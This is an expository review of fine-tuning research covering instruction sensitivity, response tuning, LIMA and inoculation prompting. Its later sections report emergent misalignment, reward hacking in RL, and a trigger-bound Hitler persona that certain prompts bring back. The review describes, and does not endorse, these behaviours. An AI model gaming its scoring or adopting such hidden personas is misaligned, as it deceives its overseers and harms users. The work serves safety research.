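A common way to measure the effect of form is to give a model several paraphrases of one instruction and see how much its score varies. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, defines instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation of the score across the paraphrases:

S = standard deviation of M(θ, I₁), …, M(θ, I₁₀)

Here θ is a model, I₁ to I₁₀ are ten wordings of the instruction, and M is the model's score with each. If a model scored 0.6 with five of the wordings and 0.8 with the other five, its sensitivity would be about 0.105.

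Choi fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3, all already instruction-tuned, to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each run used one fixed training instruction, either a short one (A) or a longer one that defined relevance in detail (B). None of the ten test instructions exactly matched a training instruction. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model ranks 100 candidate passages.

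| Model size | Mean score before | Mean after A | Mean after B | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after A | Sensitivity after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion | 0.638 | 0.724 | 0.710 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 billion | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the largest model, it fell after training with instruction A and rose after training with instruction B, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two instructions was reliable for this model, so the choice of training instruction can matter, though that choice had no clear effect in Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B.

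Training with one fixed instruction made the smaller models more robust, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the Sokoban experiment. A model that understands all ten paraphrases and a model that ignores them will both do the same task each time and get similar scores, so low sensitivity doesn't show which kind of model it is. If Lin and colleagues had only reworded the Sokoban rules and kept the original action names, their fixed-prompt model would probably have solved about 98% of the puzzles with every wording, and so looked very robust, even though it was ignoring the instruction.

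To tell the two apart, researchers need instructions that call for different answers to the same input. For example, they could swap the meanings of the two labels, or ask whether the passage is written in formal language. A model that understands instructions should then change its answers. All ten of Choi's wordings ask for the same judgement, so they can't distinguish the two explanations, and Choi acknowledges that the results don't identify the mechanism. The smaller models' scores still varied a little after training, so the wording still had some effect.

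Measured sensitivity also depends on how researchers get the model's answer. In a second task, judging whether products match a search, Choi let the 8-billion-parameter model write its answer freely. Sensitivity rose from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017 after fine-tuning, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two allowed labels, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. The model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time, so formatting errors don't explain the difference. Small changes in sensitivity are therefore hard to interpret.

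### Unfamiliar wordings after instruction tuning

Models tuned on many instructions can still depend on particular wordings. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) collected 319 new instructions from 36 graduate students in language processing for tasks from two large benchmarks, and compared them with suitable instructions from the models' training data. Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0++ all did worse with the new wordings, losing an average of 2 to 6 points. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca's accuracy fell from 32% to 16% on classification with several categories.

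The scores also varied more across new instructions than across familiar ones, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points versus 2.1 for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. The gap in accuracy between familiar and new wordings did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

On seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction asked for the same type of answer, and it may have done little harm because the question itself made the task fairly clear. The researchers scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so badly formatted replies do not explain the lower scores with new instructions.

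Adding paraphrases to the training data did not fix this. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on a small set of automatically paraphrased instructions, its accuracy with new wordings fell by more than 9 points on one benchmark. They got better results when they kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a short prefix of artificial tokens, with a penalty whenever two wordings of an instruction led to different predictions. This raised accuracy with new wordings on the same benchmark by about 2 points for Flan-T5 and 4 for Alpaca.

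### How many different instructions a model needs

Paraphrases vary the wording of an instruction without changing the answer, whereas the random action names in Sokoban did change it, so a model had to read them. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, studied how much of this second kind of variety is necessary. Their task is to rewrite a string of letters according to a rule. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", because it replaces only the first match.

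The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples and varied the number of rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules that had not appeared in training. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never succeeded on new ones, however many examples they had of each, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with a handful of examples per rule. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

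The output depends on the rule, so the instruction was informative in all of these runs, but that was not enough for generalisation. With a few hundred rules, a model can presumably learn what to do for each one separately, as if the rules were arbitrary labels, but with thousands, reading the rule is simpler. This would explain the abrupt change, although Zhang and colleagues offer no theory of it.

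The variety of rules mattered as well as their number. Some models trained only on rules with a particular pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc") or repeated groups ("abcabc"). They could apply new rules with the same pattern but scored zero on less regular ones. Combining two patterns didn't help, but adding a third, mirrored groups, helped as long as there were more than 500 rules. Dividing the examples unevenly among rules did little harm when there were at least 10,000 rules. With 1,000, accuracy dropped sharply once a few rules took up most of the examples, because too few rules were well represented.

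Pretrained models gave similar results on harder tasks. Llama-2-7B had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters. After training on few instructions, it got only the easy cases right, where the word was missing and the sentence had to be copied unchanged. In *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), an extended version of the work, the researchers trained Mistral-7B to apply algebraic rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to longer expressions. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more rules made the model better at applying new ones.

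The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 come from a small network that had to learn what a rule is from scratch, so they don't indicate how many instructions a large pretrained model needs. The distinction between the two kinds of variety is more likely to apply to large models too, and it fits the earlier finding that extra wordings of each task hardly helped FLAN.

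## Fine-tuning on answers alone or on one narrow task

The small GPT-2 models that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch had to be trained on hundreds of different rules before they could apply a new one. A pretrained base model needs much less, and can learn to follow ordinary instructions fairly well from answers alone, or even from a few hundred poems. These results are the strongest evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to pair instructions with answers.

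### LIMA and the claim that fine-tuning adds little

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version of the idea. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. Most of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

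Human raters then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Every one of LIMA's answers still came with a prompt, so the experiment showed only that a few pairs can be enough. The variety of the prompts even seemed to matter. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange gave better results than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is the title of a how-to article. (The two sites differ in other ways too, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.)

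### Training on answers alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the instructions from LIMA's data, so each training example was an empty user turn followed by an answer. They call training on this data "response tuning", and they use "implicit instruction tuning" for any training that makes a model follow instructions without being designed to.

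They compared each adapted model with a copy of the same base model tuned on LIMA's full pairs. A language model judged which of the two answers to each test request was better, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good. The table shows win rates in percent, including those from two further experiments described below.

| Adaptation | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
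|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Answers only | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4 | not tested |

An answer can reveal its instruction, for example by opening with "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects to create carbon offsets". OLMo's win rate stayed at about 43% after GPT-4 rewrote the 99 such openings it found among the 1,030 answers. The "user" and "assistant" labels on the two turns might also have indicated what to do, but Llama still won 41.8% of the time when they were replaced with "A" and "B".

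An, Kim and Kim (2024) ran much the same experiment on newer models in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They removed the user's marker as well as the instruction, so training examples began with the assistant's marker. They trained four base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2) on the answers from the Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly datasets. Dolly has 15,000 examples written by people.

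Three students rated the answers to 805 requests and found 94% to 99% of the untuned models' answers unacceptable. Averaged over the three datasets, the unacceptable share fell to between 7% and 16% after response tuning, and to between 3% and 10% after ordinary instruction tuning.

Training on texts that weren't answers also improved the model's answers. An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 excerpts from news articles, which GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational style. GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers rose from 2.1 to 3.2, compared with 3.7 for training on LIMA's answers and 3.9 for training on LIMA's full instruction-answer pairs.

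### Why a base model doesn't answer already

Both groups give the same explanation for their results. A base model has learned from pretraining which answers go with which instructions, for instance from question-and-answer threads on the web. It rarely gives those answers, because other continuations are more likely. Fine-tuning on answers makes an answer the likely continuation.

Suppose a base model is given the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". It assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a second request, such as one for a cake recipe, 1 in a million to a tiramisu recipe, and 1 in a billion to a good answer to some unrelated question. If training makes everything that looks like an answer 10,000 times more likely relative to other text, the tiramisu recipe becomes ten times more likely than the second request. It also remains 1,000 times more likely than the unrelated answer, even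 though training never linked the recipe to the word "tiramisu".

Hewitt and colleagues tested the second half of this explanation. They took pairs of instructions from Alpaca and checked whether a model, given one instruction, assigned a higher probability to its answer than to the other instruction's answer. Guessing would succeed half the time. The base Llama-2-7B succeeded 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%.

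This test is fairly easy, though, because the wrong answer is usually about something else, so a model can pass by matching topics. Passing doesn't show that the base model can tell apart two instructions about the same text, such as "summarise this" and "translate this", which it must do for an instruction to clarify an ambiguous input.

Response-tuned models still get an instruction when they are tested. Training on answers alone teaches a model to answer rather than continue the document, which applies to every request. The test prompt must still specify what to write, for example with the words "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". The experiments therefore show that much of the skill of using an instruction comes from pretraining, but they do not establish how far instructions reduce ambiguity.

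The response-tuning results are compatible with FLAN's poor results without instructions. A response-tuned model sees no inputs in training, so it can't learn to rely on the input alone, as the FLAN model could. The scoring also differed, since FLAN's tests mostly required a specific right answer.

### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still shows a model what good answers to many kinds of request look like. To test whether this is necessary, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on one kind of data at a time: 571 poems, 374 short Python programs, or 1,000 recipes, mathematics problems or chess games. This training included the inputs, but every input in a dataset asked for the same kind of thing, such as "Write a poem called" followed by a title.

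When asked how US states got their names, a model trained only on poems explained in prose that the names usually come from geographical features or early settlers. The mathematics model listed states with explanations. As the table shows, every kind of data except chess raised the win rate well above the base model's, though to at most 30%. Chess models replied to almost everything with a chess game. The researchers suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn.

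The trained behaviour did appear when a request resembled the training data. When a request looked like school mathematics, the mathematics model used the notation of its training set. For most other requests, the only trace of the training was that the model ended its response with four hash signs and a number, as in the training solutions.

This may explain why fixed prompts hurt performance so much in Sokoban, where only the action names in the test prompts were new. A model can lose the ability to respond to a small change in a familiar prompt and still follow an instruction that looks completely different. However, neither study tested both cases on the same model.

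### Three hand-written rules

If so many kinds of training lead to instruction following, the change from a base model to one that answers may be quite simple. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues left Llama-2-7B untrained and adjusted its predictions with three rules that they wrote by hand:

- Make ending the answer more likely as the answer gets longer.
- Raise or lower the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts at every step. The rule favours list and heading marks, line breaks and the exclamation mark. It suppresses "I", "We", "What", "should" and the characters used in the turn markers.
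- Make every token that the answer already contains less likely.

Each rule gives tokens a score, and the scores change the base model's probabilities as follows:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · e^r(w, x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, r is the total score from the rules, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A score of −4, as for the opening bracket of a turn marker, makes a token about 55 times less likely before rescaling. A repeated token gets a score of −1.5, which makes it about 4.5 times less likely. The score for ending the answer is 15 times the answer's length in tokens, divided by 250, so after 100 tokens it is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times more likely.

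The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned one, about as many as the best narrowly trained model. Removing any of the three rules lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the first, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third.

None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, so whatever fits the request in these answers must come from the base model. This is the cleanest evidence for the explanation above. The answers are often mediocre, though. The researchers printed three examples without selecting for quality and thought only one, on the rules of kickball, was really good. They had also tuned the rules on a separate set of requests, so finding the rules took some knowledge of how base models go wrong.

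### Instructions in the pretraining data

A base model may be able to use instructions because its pretraining data already contained instruction-tuning examples. Nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama-2. OLMo is a better test because its developers didn't intentionally include such data, and its results were similar. An and colleagues also tested OLMo and got a somewhat lower win rate of 37%.

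Web text from before chat assistants still contains many questions with answers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used much older text. They trained a 13-billion-parameter base model on English text from before 1931, apart from a few later documents that their filter missed. They turned it into a conversation partner by fine-tuning it on instruction-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then trained it on preferences from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which raised Claude's rating of how well it followed instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

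So a model can learn to converse without having read the modern web. But this training included paired instructions and a lot of feedback, so it doesn't show that answers alone would have been enough. Response tuning on talkie's base model would be a much better test of whether a model can learn to use instructions from ordinary prose.

The question may soon be hard to ask about new models. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned pretraining documents into billions of instruction-answer pairs, using about 18 million templates based on real users' requests. If a developer pretrains a model on these pairs from the start, there is no base model without instruction tuning.

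### Later tests of the LIMA claim

*LIMA* measured success mainly by which answers people preferred. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argues that a small set of examples is not enough and criticises *LIMA* for reporting no benchmark tests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) ran such tests in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, and their results show how misleading preferences can be. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then tested both on new school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%.

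The win rates for response tuning come from this kind of judge, so they may partly reflect style. It is somewhat reassuring that An and colleagues found similar benchmark results for answers-only and paired training. For all four of their models, average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by at most about 2 points. Both kinds of training lowered the average compared with the untuned model, as one would expect if they mainly changed how the model responds.

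When training models on specific tasks, however, Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors in mathematics had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, scores rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. The steady rise doesn't settle the matter, though, because the extra examples might be teaching new skills or making existing ones more reliable, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

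*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes asking whether training makes behaviour a model can already reach more likely or extends what it can reach. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) provides an example of the first. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2 models' scores by up to 52 points on questions about where things were in a story. It brought no improvement on an implicit test of the same ability, where the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The evidence is less clear for mathematics. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that simple changes to a base model were enough to make it safer and less toxic, but left a gap on school mathematics and on a test of truthfulness.

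In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to make the hypothesis testable by measuring the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, with free use of a model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, and its length measures how much information the adaptation adds. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that short programs are enough for many difficult tasks.

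With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 72.2% on school mathematics, while none of the base models Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored above 30% without help. This supports the hypothesis even for reasoning, where its critics had found it weakest. Reaching the best possible score with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took much longer programs, about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for IFEval, which tests whether answers meet precise, checkable requirements. After the full course of later training, fewer than 10,000 bits were enough for both, though that training had included data for these tests. The researchers set no limit on what counts as short, so their results measure how superficial an adaptation is, without settling whether it counts as superficial. The program lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

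### Where paired instructions still help

Response tuning also does worse than instruction tuning at meeting precise requirements. An and colleagues used a benchmark that splits each request into separate requirements and counts how many an answer meets. Their untuned models met 21% to 36% of the requirements. The models met 60% to 74% after training on Alpaca's answers alone, and 68% to 79% after training on the full instruction-answer pairs. Answers alone thus gave 80% to 90% of the improvement, but the remaining difference is noticeable in use. For example, when asked for physics questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons, the response-tuned Llama wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

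The gap was often larger when a model had to decide whether to answer at all. The researchers mixed 500 refusals of harmful requests into 1,000 ordinary answers, then trained some models on full instruction-answer pairs and others on the answers alone. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models refused, averaged over four test sets. Each cell lists the result for full pairs first, then for answers alone.

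| Base model | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92 / 88 | 93 / 65 | 80 / 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 / 62 | 92 / 71 | 77 / 85 |
| Mistral-7B | 89 / 49 | 87 / 39 | 69 / 41 |

The answers-only models had refused 18% to 43% of harmful requests when their training data contained no refusals, so they learned something from the added refusals about which requests to refuse. They refused at most 32% of harmless questions worded to resemble harmful ones, so they were not simply refusing more of everything. The refusals helped because many of them mention what is wrong with the request, such as violence towards animals.

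An and colleagues describe these refusal rates as approaching those of paired training. That fits Gemma-2-9B with two of the datasets, but not Mistral. With Alpaca and Dolly, Mistral refused about half as many harmful requests as its paired version did. Refusals alone show a model that some requests should be declined and roughly why, while pairs also show which requests those are. The results are also noisy. Trained on LIMA's answers, Mistral refused 60% of harmful requests with 100 refusals in the data and 41% with 500. Training on answers alone did better only for Llama with LIMA, and that model also refused 29% of the harmless questions, compared with 13% after paired training.

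## Fine-tuning with an instruction that asks for unwanted behaviour

A training answer shows what a model should write, but not why. Suppose someone asks for help with a web app, and the answer in the training data contains a security hole. That answer might come from a malicious assistant, a careless one, or one helping a teacher prepare examples of bad code. A model trained on thousands of such answers could move towards any of these characters.

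An instruction can help even when the task is unambiguous, as it is in a request for code. If the training prompt asks for insecure code, an insecure answer is no longer a sign that the model should treat other users badly.

### Insecure code for a class

The first evidence came from a control experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then also misbehaved on topics unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This spread from a narrow bad behaviour to generally bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to ordinary test questions were misaligned, according to *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026).

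In the control, the training answers were the same, but the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching. The broad misalignment did not appear. Since only the requests differed, they must have changed what the model learned from the answers. Models trained this way still write insecure code about as often as those trained without the reason, so they did learn the narrow habit.

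Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and found a weakness in it. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone was not the cause. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

### Spanish answers in capital letters

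In October 2025, two groups turned the idea into a training method, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained on prompts that included an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, and left the instruction out when they tested the model.

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then showed both traits when answering unrelated chat requests. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model replied in English, often in capitals, although all the training answers were in Spanish. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it replied in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

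The researchers repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of answers with only one of the two traits, under two test prompts. The model trained without inoculation scores low because it usually showed both.

| Instruction in training | English in capitals, "You are a helpful assistant." | Ordinary Spanish, same prompt | English in capitals, "Be concise." added | Ordinary Spanish, same prompt |
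|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Speak Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Use capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

Adding "Be concise." to the test prompt doubled the success rate of the Spanish instruction, so a single test prompt can be a misleading measure of how well the method works.

These results are compatible with the theory, in which an instruction that never changes provides no information, because the theory's measure, I(Y;Z|X), only covers the training data. The model could already follow instructions, and this one made Spanish the expected language. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of the first Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on that word falls from 4.6 to 0.1, so making the model favour Spanish in general can reduce it only slightly further. Tan and colleagues similarly explain that an inoculated trait is less surprising, so there is less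 pressure on the model to change.

A second experiment fits the theory more directly. Half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had the instruction. The model then answered new requests in French, but without the instruction it had used Spanish about 60% of the time. Here the instruction did vary with the language of the answer, so training rewarded the model for using it.

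### Does the meaning of the instruction matter?

Tan and colleagues also tested the method on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment that GPT-4.1 learned from training on insecure code. It also worked for two other datasets, one with answers that exploit their scoring criteria and one with harmless but eccentric preferences, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos". The models kept the narrow habits from their training data, perhaps because the instruction named the broad trait rather than those habits.

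For insecure code, the researchers compared several instructions. The one about malice worked, and so did one saying that the model's code often had a subtle error. A placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless marker. The effect therefore doesn't come merely from extra text that is present in training and absent from the test.

A two-stage experiment gives the best evidence that an instruction works through what the model already associates with it. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when its prompt said "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob." Then they trained it on German answers only. If these came with the Alice prompt, the model went on speaking Spanish as Bob, but if they came with a neutral prompt, it spoke German as Bob too. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt gave no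 protection. (In a similar test with capitals and Spanish, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.)

Other results fit less well. "You are evil" protected much less than prompts containing the word "malicious", though the two words mean nearly the same. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving copy of itself. It then named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Instructions to love owls and to hate owls both prevented this increase, but an instruction to love birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered, rather than the preference. That is still compatible with an explanation based on surprise, but not with the idea that the instruction always supplies a reason for the answers.

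### Four kinds of flawed data

Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model can learn something useful from flawed answers by training models on four datasets, each combining a skill with a fault.

| Model | Fault in the training answers | Instruction asking for it | Unrelated instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Code that passes the one visible test by returning the expected value | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | "Do not write any code in C#" |
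| Llama 3 8B | High ratings for all restaurant reviews that mention ambiance, low for the rest | Reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment | The same about shoe size |
| Gemma 2B | Praise and agreement for users, who were always right in training | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | "Answer in English" |
| Qwen2-7B | Persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | Write the reply in English |

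In all four cases, the best instructions reduced the fault compared with ordinary training, and unrelated instructions did worse. The method also did better than ordinary training with a warning added to the test prompt.

In the coding experiment, every training answer was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions the model solved more new problems properly than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned Python syntax and how to follow a request, which is plausible for a base model. In the restaurant experiment, they tested on reviews where the link with ambiance was reversed, and the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false link.

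The effect depended on the instruction's exact wording and on which behaviour it asked for. In the experiment on agreement with users, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Training with instructions to praise the user reduced praise afterwards, but the model agreed with wrong solutions as much as before.

### When the method should work

Wichers and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. For any trait,

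T_after = T_before + k (T_data − T_instr)

T_before is the level of the trait before fine-tuning without the instruction, and T_instr is the level before fine-tuning with it. T_data is the level that the training data rewards. T_after is the level after fine-tuning without the instruction. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it.

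Suppose k = 1 and traits are measured on a scale from 0 to 100. A bad trait starts at 5, and the data rewards a level of 80. An irrelevant instruction leaves the trait at 5, so training adds 75 and the model ends at 80. An instruction that raises the untrained model to 70 leaves only 10 to add, so the model ends at 15. Similarly, if a good trait starts at 20 and the data rewards 90, the model reaches 90 when the instruction doesn't change the trait. If the instruction raises it to 60, the model ends at 50. A good instruction therefore raises the bad trait in the untrained model without affecting the good one, and developers can check both before training.

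To test the formula, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief. The model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training, but hardly any briefer. They then trained on empathetic and playful answers, with an instruction to be playful. The instruction kept playfulness down but also blocked most of the empathy, presumably because playful answers tend to be warm. Across 32 combinations of data, instruction and trait, k was close to 1.

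In the main experiments, the formula worked as a rough guide. The correlation between how strongly an instruction drew out the fault beforehand and how well it protected against it was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the toxic replies, and 0.57 both for agreement with users and for coding with a second model, Mixtral. For Qwen2-7B in the coding experiment, none of the instructions drew out any cheating beforehand, but they still protected against it. The researchers attributed the lack of cheating to the base model not following instructions. The instructions might still have made cheating more likely without producing any in the samples, but nobody measured that.

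The formula also assumes that the fine-tuned model fully matches the training data. In early experiments on coding and toxic replies, longer training weakened the protection, possibly because it overrode the model's original understanding of the instruction.

### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic

Both groups studied only SFT. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The models learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, and this led to wider misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the models during training that such exploits were acceptable reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the method when training Claude. When the Anthropic researchers instead rewrote the prompts of finished attempts and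 fine-tuned a model on the results, it still became misaligned, especially on tasks where it acted as an agent.

One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, which it wrote with the instruction in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with SFT on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. They put the training instruction back into the prompt and asked questions on other topics. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written its training data, and 11.6% when it had written the data itself. In a similar test, DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

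Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing before they answered. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on wrong answers that included the reasoning behind them, its misalignment under the training instruction was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% when it was trained on answers written without reasoning. But when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same training answers, misalignment was still only 6.3%, so most of the improvement had some other cause.

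### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted trait, but show it only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought misalignment back in models inoculated against the effects of insecure code. The prompts "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree.

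Dubiński and colleagues found the same with harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

The clearest case mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions, and the test, asked for the same unusual answer format. After training without an added instruction, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so in nine of ten runs when tested without a system prompt (a message that sets the model's general instructions). When tested with that instruction as the system prompt, it gave its name as Hitler nearly every time. Models trained without the instruction never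 did so under the same prompt, so the training had tied the persona to the instruction.

The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also often brought the persona back. This resembles the Sokoban result, where models trained on one fixed prompt kept their trained behaviour after the prompt's meaning had changed. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back in some runs, at rates of up to 90%. But the same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models that had never been inoculated, so inoculation can't fully explain the effect.

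A narrower training instruction, which asked for answers that a well-known person from the 20th century might give, limited the persona to a smaller range of prompts. Without a system prompt, no model trained with this instruction claimed to be Hitler, and the persona returned only with prompts very close to the instruction. Two instructions are too few to show that the instruction's precision was the reason.

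Testers have difficulty guessing which prompts will bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some help by showing that the prompts that do this most strongly produce internal states similar to those produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicts the trait's return better than the text of the prompts does.

### A special mode with a new name

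If ordinary words in the instruction cause the problem, a made-up word might avoid it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing a special mode, named by the new token, in which AI systems misbehave for research purposes but remain safe otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, using prompts that placed it in this mode.

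The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. None of the test prompts contained the new token.

| Documents about the mode | Test prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | "You are an AI assistant." | 49 | 41 |
| Yes | "You are an AI assistant." | 21 | 17 |
| Yes | The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38 | 27 |
| Yes | The same, "in simulation mode" | 43 | 33 |
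| Yes | The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51 | 37 |

The documents more than halved misalignment, but mentioning a "quarantine mode" undid nearly all of the benefit. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the model had given almost no misaligned answers under any of the four prompts. A new token therefore did not reliably confine the trait. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about equally well on the other tests.

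The documents' content explains only part of the effect. When the documents described a mode in which the AI was merely obsessed with baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaved well as usual, misalignment still fell by an average of 9 points on risky advice and 13 on the other tests.

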